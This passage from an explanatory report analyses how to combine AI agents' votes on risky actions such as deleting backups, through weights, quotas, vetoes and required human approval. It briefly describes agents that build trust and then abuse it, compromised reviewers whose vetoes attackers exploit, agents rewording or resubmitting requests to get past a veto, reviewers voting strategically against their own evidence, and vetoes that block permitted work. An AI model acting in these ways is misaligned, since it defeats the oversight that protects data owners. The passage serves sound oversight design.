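This rule picks the more likely answer for every possible set of votes, so no other rule can be right more often. The result goes back to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984). Recent papers on combining language models, including *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), use the same weights.

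Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people who are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either of the two experts, who are right 90% of the time. The optimal weights are about 2.2 for each expert and 0.4 for each of the others, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. With these weights, the experts decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

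Weighting each vote by the person's accuracy does not work as well. The two experts would have 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 votes and the other three 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the vote would tie whenever both experts disagreed with all three of the others. If a coin toss settled ties, the group would be right 90.2% of the time, which loses half of the gain from weighting.

The weights do not have to be exact. Shapley and Grofman point out that weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 would produce the same winning coalitions as the optimal weights, as would many other sets. An error in estimating someone's accuracy does harm only when it changes which groups can win, but in a close case a small error can do that. If three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to follow the third person and ignore the others. If the first person's accuracy were 65% instead, the best rule would be a simple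 majority.

Weighting helps only if reviewers differ in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that when independent judges are all only slightly better than chance, weighting's advantage over majority voting grows with the variance of their accuracies. This advantage is measured by a standard bound on the error rate. Five copies of one model with the same prompt gain nothing from weights. They also aren't independent, so the formula would count the same opinion five times. For correlated voters, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping those who tend to err together, finding the best rule inside each group, and then weighting each group as one voter.

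### Setting the quota from costs and prior odds

So far the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and both kinds of request as equally common. Neither is true of deletions. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the general rule, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give explicit formulas for it. If each reviewer is equally accurate on safe and unsafe requests and everyone votes, the weights stay the same and the quota becomes

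$$q = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_i w_i + \log\frac{\pi_u\, c_u}{\pi_s\, c_s}\right)$$

Here *π_u* and *π_s* are the proportions of unsafe and safe requests, *c_u* is the cost of approving an unsafe one, and *c_s* is the cost of rejecting a safe one. When the two products are equal, the quota is half of the total weight. The quota rises as unsafe requests become more common or more harmful.

Suppose the security agent is right 95% of the time and the other agents 80%, their errors are independent, and 1% of requests are unsafe. Before the vote, the odds are 99 to 1 that the deletion is safe. Each of the three approvals multiplies the odds by 4, and security's rejection divides them by 19, which leaves them at about 333 to 1. The recovery agent's silence doesn't change the odds if it is equally likely for safe and unsafe requests. The deletion should pass only if wrongly approving it would do less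 than about 333 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. A company that could lose its only restore points might well judge the ratio to be higher, and then the deletion should fail even though the votes make it look safer than the average request. The 1% figure is also too low if deletions from backup volumes are unsafe more often than other requests.

The break-even points in the earlier table of thresholds follow from the same method. Each reviewer in that table approved 90% of safe actions and 20% of unsafe ones, so an approval multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5 and a rejection divides them by 8. If the odds that an action is safe start at 99 to 1, they become 141 to 1 after three approvals and two rejections, about 5,070 to 1 after four approvals and one rejection, and about 183,000 to 1 after five approvals. If an unsafe approval does more than 183,000 times the harm of a false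 rejection, even a unanimous panel should not be able to approve the action.

The calculation also shows that a reviewer's approval and its objection can deserve very different weights. If a reviewer approves 99% of safe actions but also half of the unsafe ones, its approval roughly doubles the odds that an action is safe, while its rejection divides them by 50. On the logarithmic scale, the objection counts nearly six times as much as the approval. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich handle this with one weight per reviewer and an adjustment to the quota, but their model does not allow abstentions. If reviewers can abstain, storing separate scores for approval and rejection is simpler.

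Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also show that reviewers who know the rule and care about the result have no reason to vote against their own judgment when the weights are optimal. They may have a reason when reviewers differ in accuracy but get equal votes. In their example, a committee has two members with equal votes. One is always right, the other is nearly always right, and a tie goes to the more likely option. The weaker member does best by always voting for the less likely option, because that leaves every decision to the other member.

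### Where AI systems get their weights

The formulas assume that each reviewer's accuracy is known. The most direct way to measure it is to test reviewers on cases with known answers, including enough unsafe ones to measure both kinds of error. When there are no known answers, a substitute is to measure how often each reviewer agrees with the majority. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report a theorem that supports this method. If voters are independent, how far a voter's rate of agreement with the majority exceeds one half is roughly proportional to how far their accuracy exceeds one half. They compare the method to marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key.

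In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of estimating language models' accuracy from the pattern of their answers alone. The table shows their results for four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, on three tasks. The models predicted which of two answers people would prefer (UltraFeedback), answered multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and predicted which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers (ARMMAN).

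| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Weighted voting beat majority voting on every task, by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The gain was larger on MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, but accuracy on these was still poor, rising from 17% to 25%. On MMLU as a whole, the best single model did better than the weighted vote. That should not happen if the weights are accurate and the models' errors are independent, so one of those assumptions probably failed. Ai and colleagues argue that nobody could have told which model was best without known answers. An organisation that can build a test set for its reviewers can find out, and should check whether the panel beats its best member. The models tested are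 also older, and none of the tasks involved approving actions.

A reputation system updates the weights as reviewers work. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) presents one for AI agents that decide which entries to accept into a shared knowledge base. Each agent has two running totals, *α* for good outcomes and *β* for bad ones, which both start at 1. Its local reputation is *α*/(*α* + *β*). A vote that matches the final decision counts as a good outcome. The voting weight combines this reputation with a second score that depends on which other agents trust the voter. The weight has an upper and a lower limit, and newcomers start at the lower one.

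Johnson tested the design in 30 runs of a simulation with 100 agents and 1,000 entries. The agents were simple programs with fixed habits, not language models. Some voted honestly, some approved everything, some copied the voter with the highest reputation, and some built up trust to exploit it later. Honest agents made up 40% of the population in the moderate scenario and 25% in the hostile one. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

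| Version | Moderate | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation weights helped more when there were more bad agents. In both scenarios, hiding the votes until everyone had voted helped more than the weights did, although the size of that effect depends on some agents having been programmed to copy others. Reputation may even worsen the copying that hidden votes prevent, because agents can use it to choose whom to copy.

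Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X. Majority voting matched 99.1% of the programme's own decisions overall, and the weighted protocol matched 98.9%. The protocol matched more decisions than majority voting on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%) and fewer on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). A review panel is closer in size to the first group, but the protocol's advantage there was three notes out of 198.

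Finally, reviewers can state how confident they are, and the rule can weight each vote accordingly. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the theory of optimal weights from votes to degrees of belief, so this approach is sound in principle. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a yes-or-no question several times and is right 60% of the time. In the weighted vote, right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones, so only a third of the answers need to be right. With five independent answers, this raises the chance of a correct result from 68% to 91%.

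### How weights go wrong

If confidence in that example is higher for wrong answers, so that they get twice the weight of right ones, the chance of a correct result falls to 34%. Weighting by confidence helps only to the extent that confidence predicts accuracy, and a reviewer that misreads a directory name may still be very confident.

Log-odds weights make overconfidence worse because they have no upper limit. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time should have a weight of 2.2. If it claims to be right 99.9% of the time and the organisation believes it, its weight rises to 6.9, enough to outvote three equally accurate reviewers with weights of 2.2 each. Calibration corrects this by replacing the reviewer's stated confidence with how often it has been right when stating that confidence.

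Calibrating the highest weights takes a lot of data. A reviewer that makes no mistakes on 300 unsafe test cases could still misjudge about 1% of unsafe cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. This suggests capping each reviewer's weight at what its test record can support, which here is about 4.6. Caps can make results worse when the best reviewers deserve more weight. In Johnson's simulation, removing a cap on reputation farming raised the share of good entries by about one percentage point and concentrated reputation in fewer agents.

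Weights can also become outdated, because a reviewer's accuracy can change overnight when its developer updates the model or when it starts to see a new kind of request. Johnson's protocol shrinks old evidence over time, but it shrinks *α* and *β* in the same proportion, so an idle agent's local reputation does not change. The decay only makes the reputation respond faster to new evidence. An agent with totals of 90 and 10 has a reputation of 0.90, and ten bad votes in a row lower it to 0.82. If decay has reduced the totals to 9 and 1, the same ten votes lower it to 0.45. After a model update, even this faster response is too slow for a panel that guards backups, and it would be safer to reset the weight and test the reviewer again.

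Slow updating also helps an agent that builds trust in order to abuse it. After 98 good votes and no bad ones, an agent's local reputation in this system is 0.99. One bad vote lowers it to 0.98, whether that vote approved a poor encyclopedia entry or the deletion of a database. Johnson adds a larger penalty for agents that approved an entry that was later retracted. This makes sense for a knowledge base, where a bad entry can be removed, but the penalty comes too late to prevent a deletion. The simulation included agents that build trust and then abuse it, but its results cover the whole population and do not show how much damage these agents did.

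Decay limits how long a reviewer can continue to misuse its weight, but only the cap and the quota limit what it can do the first time. If no weight can exceed 3 and the quota is 7, at least three reviewers must approve, however good their records. This protection fails if one party controls several reviewers. Johnson notes that an attacker can create agents almost for free and spread influence among them to stay under the cap. An organisation that picks its own reviewers is less exposed to this attack than an open knowledge base.

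Basing reputation on agreement also penalizes a reviewer who is right when the majority is wrong. If the recovery agent had objected to the deletion and the majority had approved it, the objection would have counted as a bad outcome, at least until someone needed the restore points. The nexus-agents toolkit reduces the weight of any agent that always votes against the majority, on the theory that it may be malicious. But a reviewer whose job is to find problems that others miss could have much the same voting record. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the reputation system is circular, since it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the weight. Checking a sample of decisions against what happened would avoid this circularity.

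The last failure occurs in the running example, where three mild approvals outweigh one strong objection. In Johnson's simulation, an entry passes when the approving weights exceed the rejecting weights by at least 0.6, and weights are capped at 1. If the planning, cost and reliability agents each had a weight of 0.7, security could not stop the deletion even with a perfect reputation, because the margin would still be 2.1 − 1 = 1.1.

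Better estimates of overall accuracy would not fix this, because the formula for optimal weights assumes that all reviewers are answering the same question, and these agents are not. The cost agent may be excellent at judging whether the deletion saves money but only 50% accurate, no better than chance, at telling whether the directory holds restore points. In that case, its weight on the second question should be zero. Separate weights for each kind of risk would help, if the organisation has enough test cases to estimate them. Even then, enough approvals could outweigh the objection, unless the objector has a veto.

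## Safety vetoes

A usable veto has six parts, so giving the security agent a veto over the deletion leaves most of the rule unspecified. The table shows each part for the backup volume.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who can block? | The security agent or the recovery agent, each acting alone |
| Scope | Which actions? | Deleting or overwriting anything on a backup volume |
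| Grounds | For what reasons? | The action could make the live database unrecoverable |
| Confidence | How sure must the holder be? | At least a 1% chance of that harm |
| Duration | How long does the veto last? | Until a test restore works without the directory |
| Override | Who can lift it? | The person who owns the database, never the requesting agent |

Short definitions of a veto often omit some of its parts. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI researchers should have a veto over military uses of their work. Its summary defines this as a formal authority to halt later use or distribution of research when "credible risks of weaponization emerge". This definition covers the holder, scope and grounds, but not how credible a risk must be or who can lift the halt.

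How confident a holder must be before it vetoes depends on how bad a wrong approval (*c_u*) and a wrong refusal (*c_s*) would be. Blocking is better when the probability of harm exceeds *c_s*/(*c_u* + *c_s*). The 1% in the table is right if losing the restore points would be 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping the directory. A holder that vetoes only when it is fairly sure would let through most of the deletions it ought to stop.

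Software can easily ignore confidence when it applies a veto. Nomotic's *The 14 Governance Dimensions* documents a framework for controlling agents that gives each of 14 checks a score, a weight, a confidence level and a veto flag. According to Nomotic's *Architecture Overview*, the engine checks for vetoes first, and any veto sets the total to zero. Otherwise, it averages the scores, weighting each by its weight times its confidence. Low confidence therefore reduces the effect of a low score but not of a veto, so the designer has to build the confidence level into the test that sets the veto flag.

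How long a veto lasts matters because an agent can repeat its request. Suppose the security agent catches this unsafe deletion 95% of the time, and its errors on repeated requests are independent. If the database agent submits the request ten times, the chance that security approves it at least once is 40%. A veto should cover the target and the operation, so that a reworded request for the same deletion is also refused.

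### Absolute, delaying and overridable vetoes

An absolute veto is final, and the requesting agent has to find another plan. A delaying veto only postpones the action. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year. An overridable veto stands unless a specified authority lifts it, as the US Congress can do to a president's veto with a two-thirds majority in each house.

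The power to delay a vote suits the recovery agent, which might need four minutes to test a restore when voting closes after three. It could pause the vote without claiming that the deletion is dangerous. The rule then needs to limit repeated delays, which could otherwise amount to an absolute veto. It also needs to specify what happens when time runs out. If the deletion goes ahead at that point, the delay helps only if someone used it to learn something.

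The main choice in designing an override is who holds it. Suppose a panel of five agents reviews deletions. A deletion needs three approvals, the security agent either approves or vetoes, and the other four can override a veto if they all agree. The same deletions would pass under weighted voting if the security agent had two votes, the others had one each and the quota was four. Letting the other reviewers override the veto therefore reduces it to extra voting weight, which enough approvals can outvote, so an override that preserves the veto has to come from outside the panel.

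### Harms that approvals should not offset

The main argument for vetoes is that some harms should not be offset by benefits elsewhere. Nomotic's *Weights and Vetoes* introduces the problem with a case in which security allows an action and ethics blocks it. Averaging the scores can let an action pass despite such an objection. If the planning, cost and reliability agents each score the deletion 0.9 out of 1 and security scores it 0, the average is 0.675 when all four have equal weight and full confidence. That would pass a threshold of 0.6. If security is only half confident in its zero, that score counts for half as much and the average rises to 0.77, so admitting doubt helps the deletion pass.

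Taken literally, the argument would prevent an organisation from ever deleting anything, because every deletion carries some risk to its data and no benefit could offset that risk. The example veto avoids this with its 1% threshold, but setting a threshold requires a judgment about how much risk the benefits justify.

A veto can also be the best rule when the harm is large but finite. On the previous section's assumptions, including independent errors, if all four of the others approve and security rejects, the odds that the deletion is safe are

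$$99 \times 4^4 \div 19 \approx 1{,}334 \text{ to } 1$$

If a wrong approval does more than 1,334 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, security's objection should block a deletion even if everyone else approves it. Below that ratio, a veto will block some deletions that the votes justify.

The case for a veto is considerably stronger when approvals share a mistake. If all four approvals rest on the same misreading of a directory name, they provide about as much evidence as one. The odds then fall to 99 × 4 ÷ 19, or about 21 to 1, and the veto is justified once a wrong approval is about 21 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

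### The cost of each additional veto

If every reviewer has a veto, the rule is unanimity. With *n* veto-holders who each wrongly object to a safe action with probability *a*, independently of one another, the share of safe actions that they block is

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

| Veto-holders, each wrong 2% of the time | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |

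Ten reviewers who each seem reliable would thus block nearly one safe request in five. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, the reviewers would block about 1,800 safe requests and at most 100 unsafe ones, so roughly 19 out of 20 blocked requests would be safe. To keep false blocks to 5% with ten reviewers, each could wrongly block no more than 0.5% of safe requests.

The benefit of extra vetoes shrinks quickly. If each holder misses 20% of unsafe actions, two holders both miss 4% and three all miss 0.8%, which leaves little for a tenth to catch. These figures assume that the holders' errors are independent, but AI reviewers' errors are not. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were right on only 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Holders who make the same mistakes cause fewer false blocks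 than the table shows, but they also catch fewer unsafe actions.

The easiest way to reduce false blocks is to narrow the scope of each veto. If each of the ten holders can veto only within its own subject, and a typical request involves two subjects, false blocks fall from 18% to 4%.

### Trip logic in industrial safety systems

Chemical plants have long faced the same trade-off. Their automatic safety systems shut down, or "trip", a process when sensors detect danger, but a sensor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) explains the standard arrangements, which are named for the number of votes needed to trip. In a one-of-two system, either sensor can shut down the process, so each has a veto over continued operation, while a two-of-two system trips only when both sensors detect danger.

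Suppose each sensor misses a danger 1% of the time and gives a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| One-of-two | 0.01% | 4.0% |
| Two-of-two | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

One-of-two misses a danger only if both sensors do (0.01 × 0.01), but it trips if either gives a false alarm. Two-of-two trips falsely only if both sensors give a false alarm, but it misses a danger if either sensor does. Two-of-three misses fewer dangers and trips falsely less often than a single sensor, but it needs two more sensors. Kenexis finds the same pattern with equipment failure rates. A single device fails to respond to 3.3% of dangers, one-of-two to 0.14%, two-of-two to 6.6% and two-of-three to 0.43%. One-of-two also has twice the false trip rate of a single device.

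A rule that counts objections can be restated as one that counts approvals. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) states that if *M* of *N* channels can trip the plant, at least *N* − *M* + 1 must be free of false alarms to keep it running. Similarly, if five reviewers all answer, a rule that two objections block an action is the same as a rule that it needs four approvals.

One objection out of three should sometimes be enough for a veto. The sensors in a two-of-three system measure the same thing, such as the pressure in one pipe, but the agents in the running example look for different dangers. If only the recovery agent can tell that the database needs the directory, requiring a second objection makes its knowledge useless.

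The industrial design transfers better if each danger has three reviewers, any two of whom can block an action. For example, two of the three recovery reviewers could block a deletion. With the error rates in the table, ten such groups would wrongly block 1.2% of safe actions, compared with 18% for ten single veto-holders. Each group would miss 0.03% of the dangers in its subject, compared with 1% for a single reviewer. The design needs thirty reviewers, and the gain depends on the three in each group making different mistakes.

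Engineers account for shared mistakes with what Ye calls a beta factor, the proportion of failures that affect every channel at once. If one miss in ten is shared, one-of-two misses about 0.11% of dangers, eleven times as many as before, and two-of-three misses about 0.12%. One-of-two then loses most of its advantage over two-of-three but still gives far more false trips. The proportion of shared failures is probably much larger for three copies of one model.

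False trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, and that every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. Engineers could likewise lose trust in a veto that is wrong 19 times out of 20, and one who has lifted it every day for a month may not read a valid objection.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate rule, the minority veto, in which any four of fourteen AI judges could block an item. The models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Most accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. The minority veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority voting, and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers chose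 the threshold of four using feedback that people had already labelled, so an organisation would need its own labelled cases to set a threshold.

Even with the minority veto, more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback passed. The models are now old, and judging feedback differs from judging deletions, but a veto doesn't help when its holders rarely object. The minority veto also ignored missing answers, which made up 9.7% of the original data. Ignoring them worked well because most of the feedback was valid, but a panel protecting backups should not count a missing answer as approval.

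### Deadlock

Vetoes can block every proposal. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a February 2026 study from Grupo Santander's AI lab, compared four rules on the same six proposed consensus protocols, all of which had passed separate checks on fault tolerance, message cost, proofs and length of explanation. Six AI modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, assessed each design for qualities such as novelty, simplicity, proof quality and efficiency.

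| Rule | Proposals accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Hard veto: any module can block | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6, equal weights | 6 |
| Protocol designed by the modules, version 1 | 2 |
| The same protocol after one revision, version 2 | 3 |

Under the hard veto, modules focused on proofs objected to efficient designs, those focused on efficiency objected to clearly proved ones, and those focused on simplicity objected to new mechanisms. With the average, a proposal that one module scored at zero could still pass if the other five averaged 0.72.

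The modules then designed a protocol that kept some power to block. It first drops any proposal that another one matches or beats on every module's score, and any that some module scores too far below its favourite. A remaining proposal must then win enough support within a limited number of rounds and have no outstanding objections. An objection counts only if it identifies a concrete, checkable flaw. For version 2, the modules proposed changes to settings such as the permitted shortfall and the support schedule, and five of the six approved them. The running example has only a single request to delete a directory, so comparing proposals would be of little use there.

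The researchers ran each rule once and describe the results as existence proofs. The study shows that six vetoes can produce complete deadlock, but not how often they would. The 50% improvement from version 1 to version 2 amounts to one additional proposal. The modules also designed version 1 after seeing the deadlock, with instructions to accept more proposals. Because the researchers then tested it on the same six proposals, some increase was to be expected.

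The experiment can't measure safety either. All six proposals had already passed the required checks, so counting acceptances rewards leniency, and a rule that approved every proposal would have scored six. The deadlock is better evidence about the scope of vetoes than about vetoes in general, because a module that looks for novelty could block a design for being unoriginal. If members could have blocked only for a specified safety failure, the panel might have accepted most of the designs.

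### Captured reviewers and dangerous inaction

A veto gives its holder the power to obstruct. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) models committees that must be unanimous to change anything, where some members always prefer the status quo and veto every change. One such member is enough to block the committee. If each of five veto-holders independently has a 5% chance of being such a member, the panel is blocked 23% of the time. An AI reviewer could also veto every change if an attacker controls what it reads or its supplier gains from the refusal.

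A compromised reviewer with a veto can only block actions, whereas a compromised majority can approve deleting a database. This common defense of vetoes is a good reason to prefer them for destructive actions, but a poor one for actions that protect the system. An attacker with a stolen credential, for example, could use a compromised reviewer's veto to stop the credential from being cancelled.

Requiring concrete objections helps, but somebody has to judge them. In the Santander protocol, an objection stands until the module that raised it withdraws it or accepts the rebuttal, so a captured module could maintain its objection until the last round. A test or an outside authority should decide whether the objection is valid. For example, if the security module objects that the database needs the directory, successfully restoring the database without that directory should end the veto.

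Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. Industrial systems can safely trip on a single alarm because their engineers have designed a safe state for them to enter. Kenexis describes circuits that shut the plant down when they lose power, so even a broken wire causes a safe shutdown. An agent's refusal may not leave the system in a safe state. For example, if an agent refuses to act and the backup volume fills up tonight, new backups may fail.

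The remedy is to decide in advance what happens after a veto. The organisation could enlarge the volume or move the directory to cheaper storage, either of which would make room without deleting the restore points. If no alternative exists, the organisation needs to set a deadline that falls before the disk fills up and assign someone to decide by then. Vetoes should probably not apply to reversible protective steps, such as pausing an agent or suspending a credential.

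### Strategic voting under unanimity

The best-known theoretical objection to unanimity comes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*. They show that if jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity to convict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, even though the rule would be expected to protect innocent defendants. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise with the size of the jury.

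An example adapted from Bouton and colleagues shows why. Three reviewers each have private evidence that is correct two times out of three. Safe and unsafe deletions are equally common, both mistakes are equally bad, and the deletion needs all three approvals. If one reviewer's evidence suggests the deletion is unsafe, its vote matters only if the other two approve. If those two vote according to their evidence, both must have seen signs that the deletion is safe. Two signs of safety and one of danger make the deletion twice as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the reviewer does better to approve, against its own evidence.

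If reviewers with bad evidence always approved, approvals would contain no information. In equilibrium, they approve 32% of the time with three reviewers, 59% with five and 70% with seven. The table shows the share of unsafe deletions that pass.

| Reviewers | Unanimity, honest votes | Unanimity, strategic votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 16% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.05% | 22% | 17% |

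Each extra reviewer makes a unanimity rule safer if reviewers vote honestly, but less safe if they vote strategically. With seven strategic reviewers, unanimity is less safe than majority rule. Strategic voting under unanimity also leads to the rejection of more than half of the safe deletions at all three panel sizes.

The result assumes that reviewers know the rule, care more about the group's decision than about reporting accurately, and work out what the others' votes would imply. It also assumes that they cannot share their evidence and that a failure to agree ends the matter. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* changes the last two assumptions. As Bouton and colleagues summarise it, unanimity uses the jurors' information well if they can hold a new vote whenever they disagree, with no downside, or if they can talk first and have very similar preferences.

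*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that whether unanimity gives poor results depends on how informative the most unfavourable signals are. In the example, each good sign only doubles the odds of safety. With five reviewers, a bad sign that divided the odds by 16 or more would at least cancel out four good ones, and the reviewer who saw it would have no reason to hide it. A failed test restore could easily be that strong, but a suspicious directory name would not.

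People vote strategically in laboratory experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many participants in groups of three and six voted to convict under a unanimity rule when their own information pointed to innocence, although the groups' decisions did not fully match the theory. There is little evidence on whether AI models do the same. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can find a dishonest ballot that gets them a better result. The benchmark covers elections under five rules other than unanimity, and it includes reference baselines but no results from models.

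The assumptions fit a typical AI reviewer badly. A security agent that must report whether a deletion endangers the database has no obvious reason to consider what the other votes imply. It might do so if designers tell it that all five reviewers must approve and that it should help the panel reach the best decision. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving the rule out of the prompt and asking about the specific danger, although a capable model might still guess the rule.

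The security agent's incentive to approve despite bad evidence is also weaker when a wrong approval is much more harmful than a wrong refusal. In the earlier calculation, if security has seen bad evidence but the other four agents all approve, the odds of safety are 1,334 to 1. A strategic security agent that shares the company's priorities would still veto if a wrong approval were more than 1,334 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, which is the same condition that makes the veto the right rule.

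Bouton and colleagues propose a rule that lets members object without blocking. Each member can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if at least *k* members consent and nobody vetoes. In their three-person example with *k* = 2, members with bad evidence can honestly dissent, and the group decides as well as an honest majority would. In a second equilibrium, members behave as they would under unanimity, but Bouton and colleagues consider it less plausible.

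*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu) also combines an approval threshold with vetoes, but under its rule any rejection from a veto-holder is a veto. A security agent with mild doubts about a deletion must therefore block it, abstain or approve. If rejecting and vetoing were separate options, the agent could reject a deletion that merely looks careless, let the vote count determine the outcome, and save its veto for a deletion that would destroy the restore points.

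## Rules that require a human decision

Suppose the company forbids any deletion from a backup volume until the person who owns the database has approved it. If the owner is on a plane, the deletion waits, even if all five agents have approved it.

Giving the owner a heavy vote is less reliable. As with security's weighted veto, the protection could disappear if someone added an agent without raising the quota. And if the owner's vote met the quota by itself, the owner could pass the deletion against the objections of all five agents. A human-required rule avoids both problems by never adding the owner's answer to the agents' votes. It checks two conditions separately:

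$$\text{approve} \iff h = \text{approve} \ \text{ and } \ f(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \text{approve}$$

Here *h* is the owner's answer, and *f* is whatever rule combines the agents' verdicts. Adding agents affects only the second condition. The company can also drop that condition and treat the agents' verdicts as advice to the owner.

### What the rule has to specify

The rule's trigger determines which actions go to a person. Ordinary code can recognise "any deletion on a backup volume" from the action request. A trigger such as "any risky action" depends on an estimate of risk, often a model's, and if the model underestimates an action's risk, the action never reaches the person.

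The company then has to choose someone qualified to answer. The database owner knows which restore points matter, while the engineer on call may know only that the disk is nearly full. The person also needs the authority to refuse, which a junior engineer with orders to free up space tonight may not have in practice. If the company asks two people, it should keep each from seeing the other's answer, because the second might just go along with the first.

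A person who sees only the delete command and a directory called "active" could easily repeat the database agent's mistake. A more useful prompt would include the age of the files, the result of the last test restore and the security agent's objection. The permitted answers also matter, because an owner who can only approve or refuse cannot tell the agent to move the directory to cheaper storage instead.

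Like the other rules, this one needs a deadline and a set outcome if the person doesn't respond. If silence counts as approval, the rule no longer requires a human decision and only gives the person a limited time to object. That may be enough for a reversible action, but not for deleting restore points.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Most of the article does not require a person to approve anything. On its face, this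 allows a system to make many decisions that nobody looks at individually, as long as someone can step in.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a human decision for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

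The paragraph requires a set number of confirmations but doesn't limit how many people the organisation may ask. Suppose each person wrongly confirms a false match 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the organisation asks exactly two people, both wrongly confirm it 4% of the time. If it can ask up to five people and stop when two have confirmed, it gets two wrong confirmations 26% of the time. An organisation that wants the protection of two checks should treat one refusal as final, or at least record everyone it asked.

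Systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

The rule does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act and its timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

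Once it applies, inspectors can easily check that two names appear beside each match, but it is harder to find out whether those two people would have noticed a false match. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works.

A recent understanding between the United States and China has much less detail. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first referred to "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", so it is unclear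 which decisions require a human. "Involved" could mean approving a strike or just receiving a report about it. Bessent's account leaves out who is qualified to decide, how long they have and what happens if they don't respond. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism

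*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a detailed procedure for sending agents' decisions to people. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it.

A program outside the agent enforces the procedure, so the agent cannot opt out. Ten kinds of trigger can send a decision to a person, including a written policy, an exhausted budget and the agent's statement that it is unsure. Five of the ten, including signs of serious harm, must apply whether or not the agent has expressed doubt.

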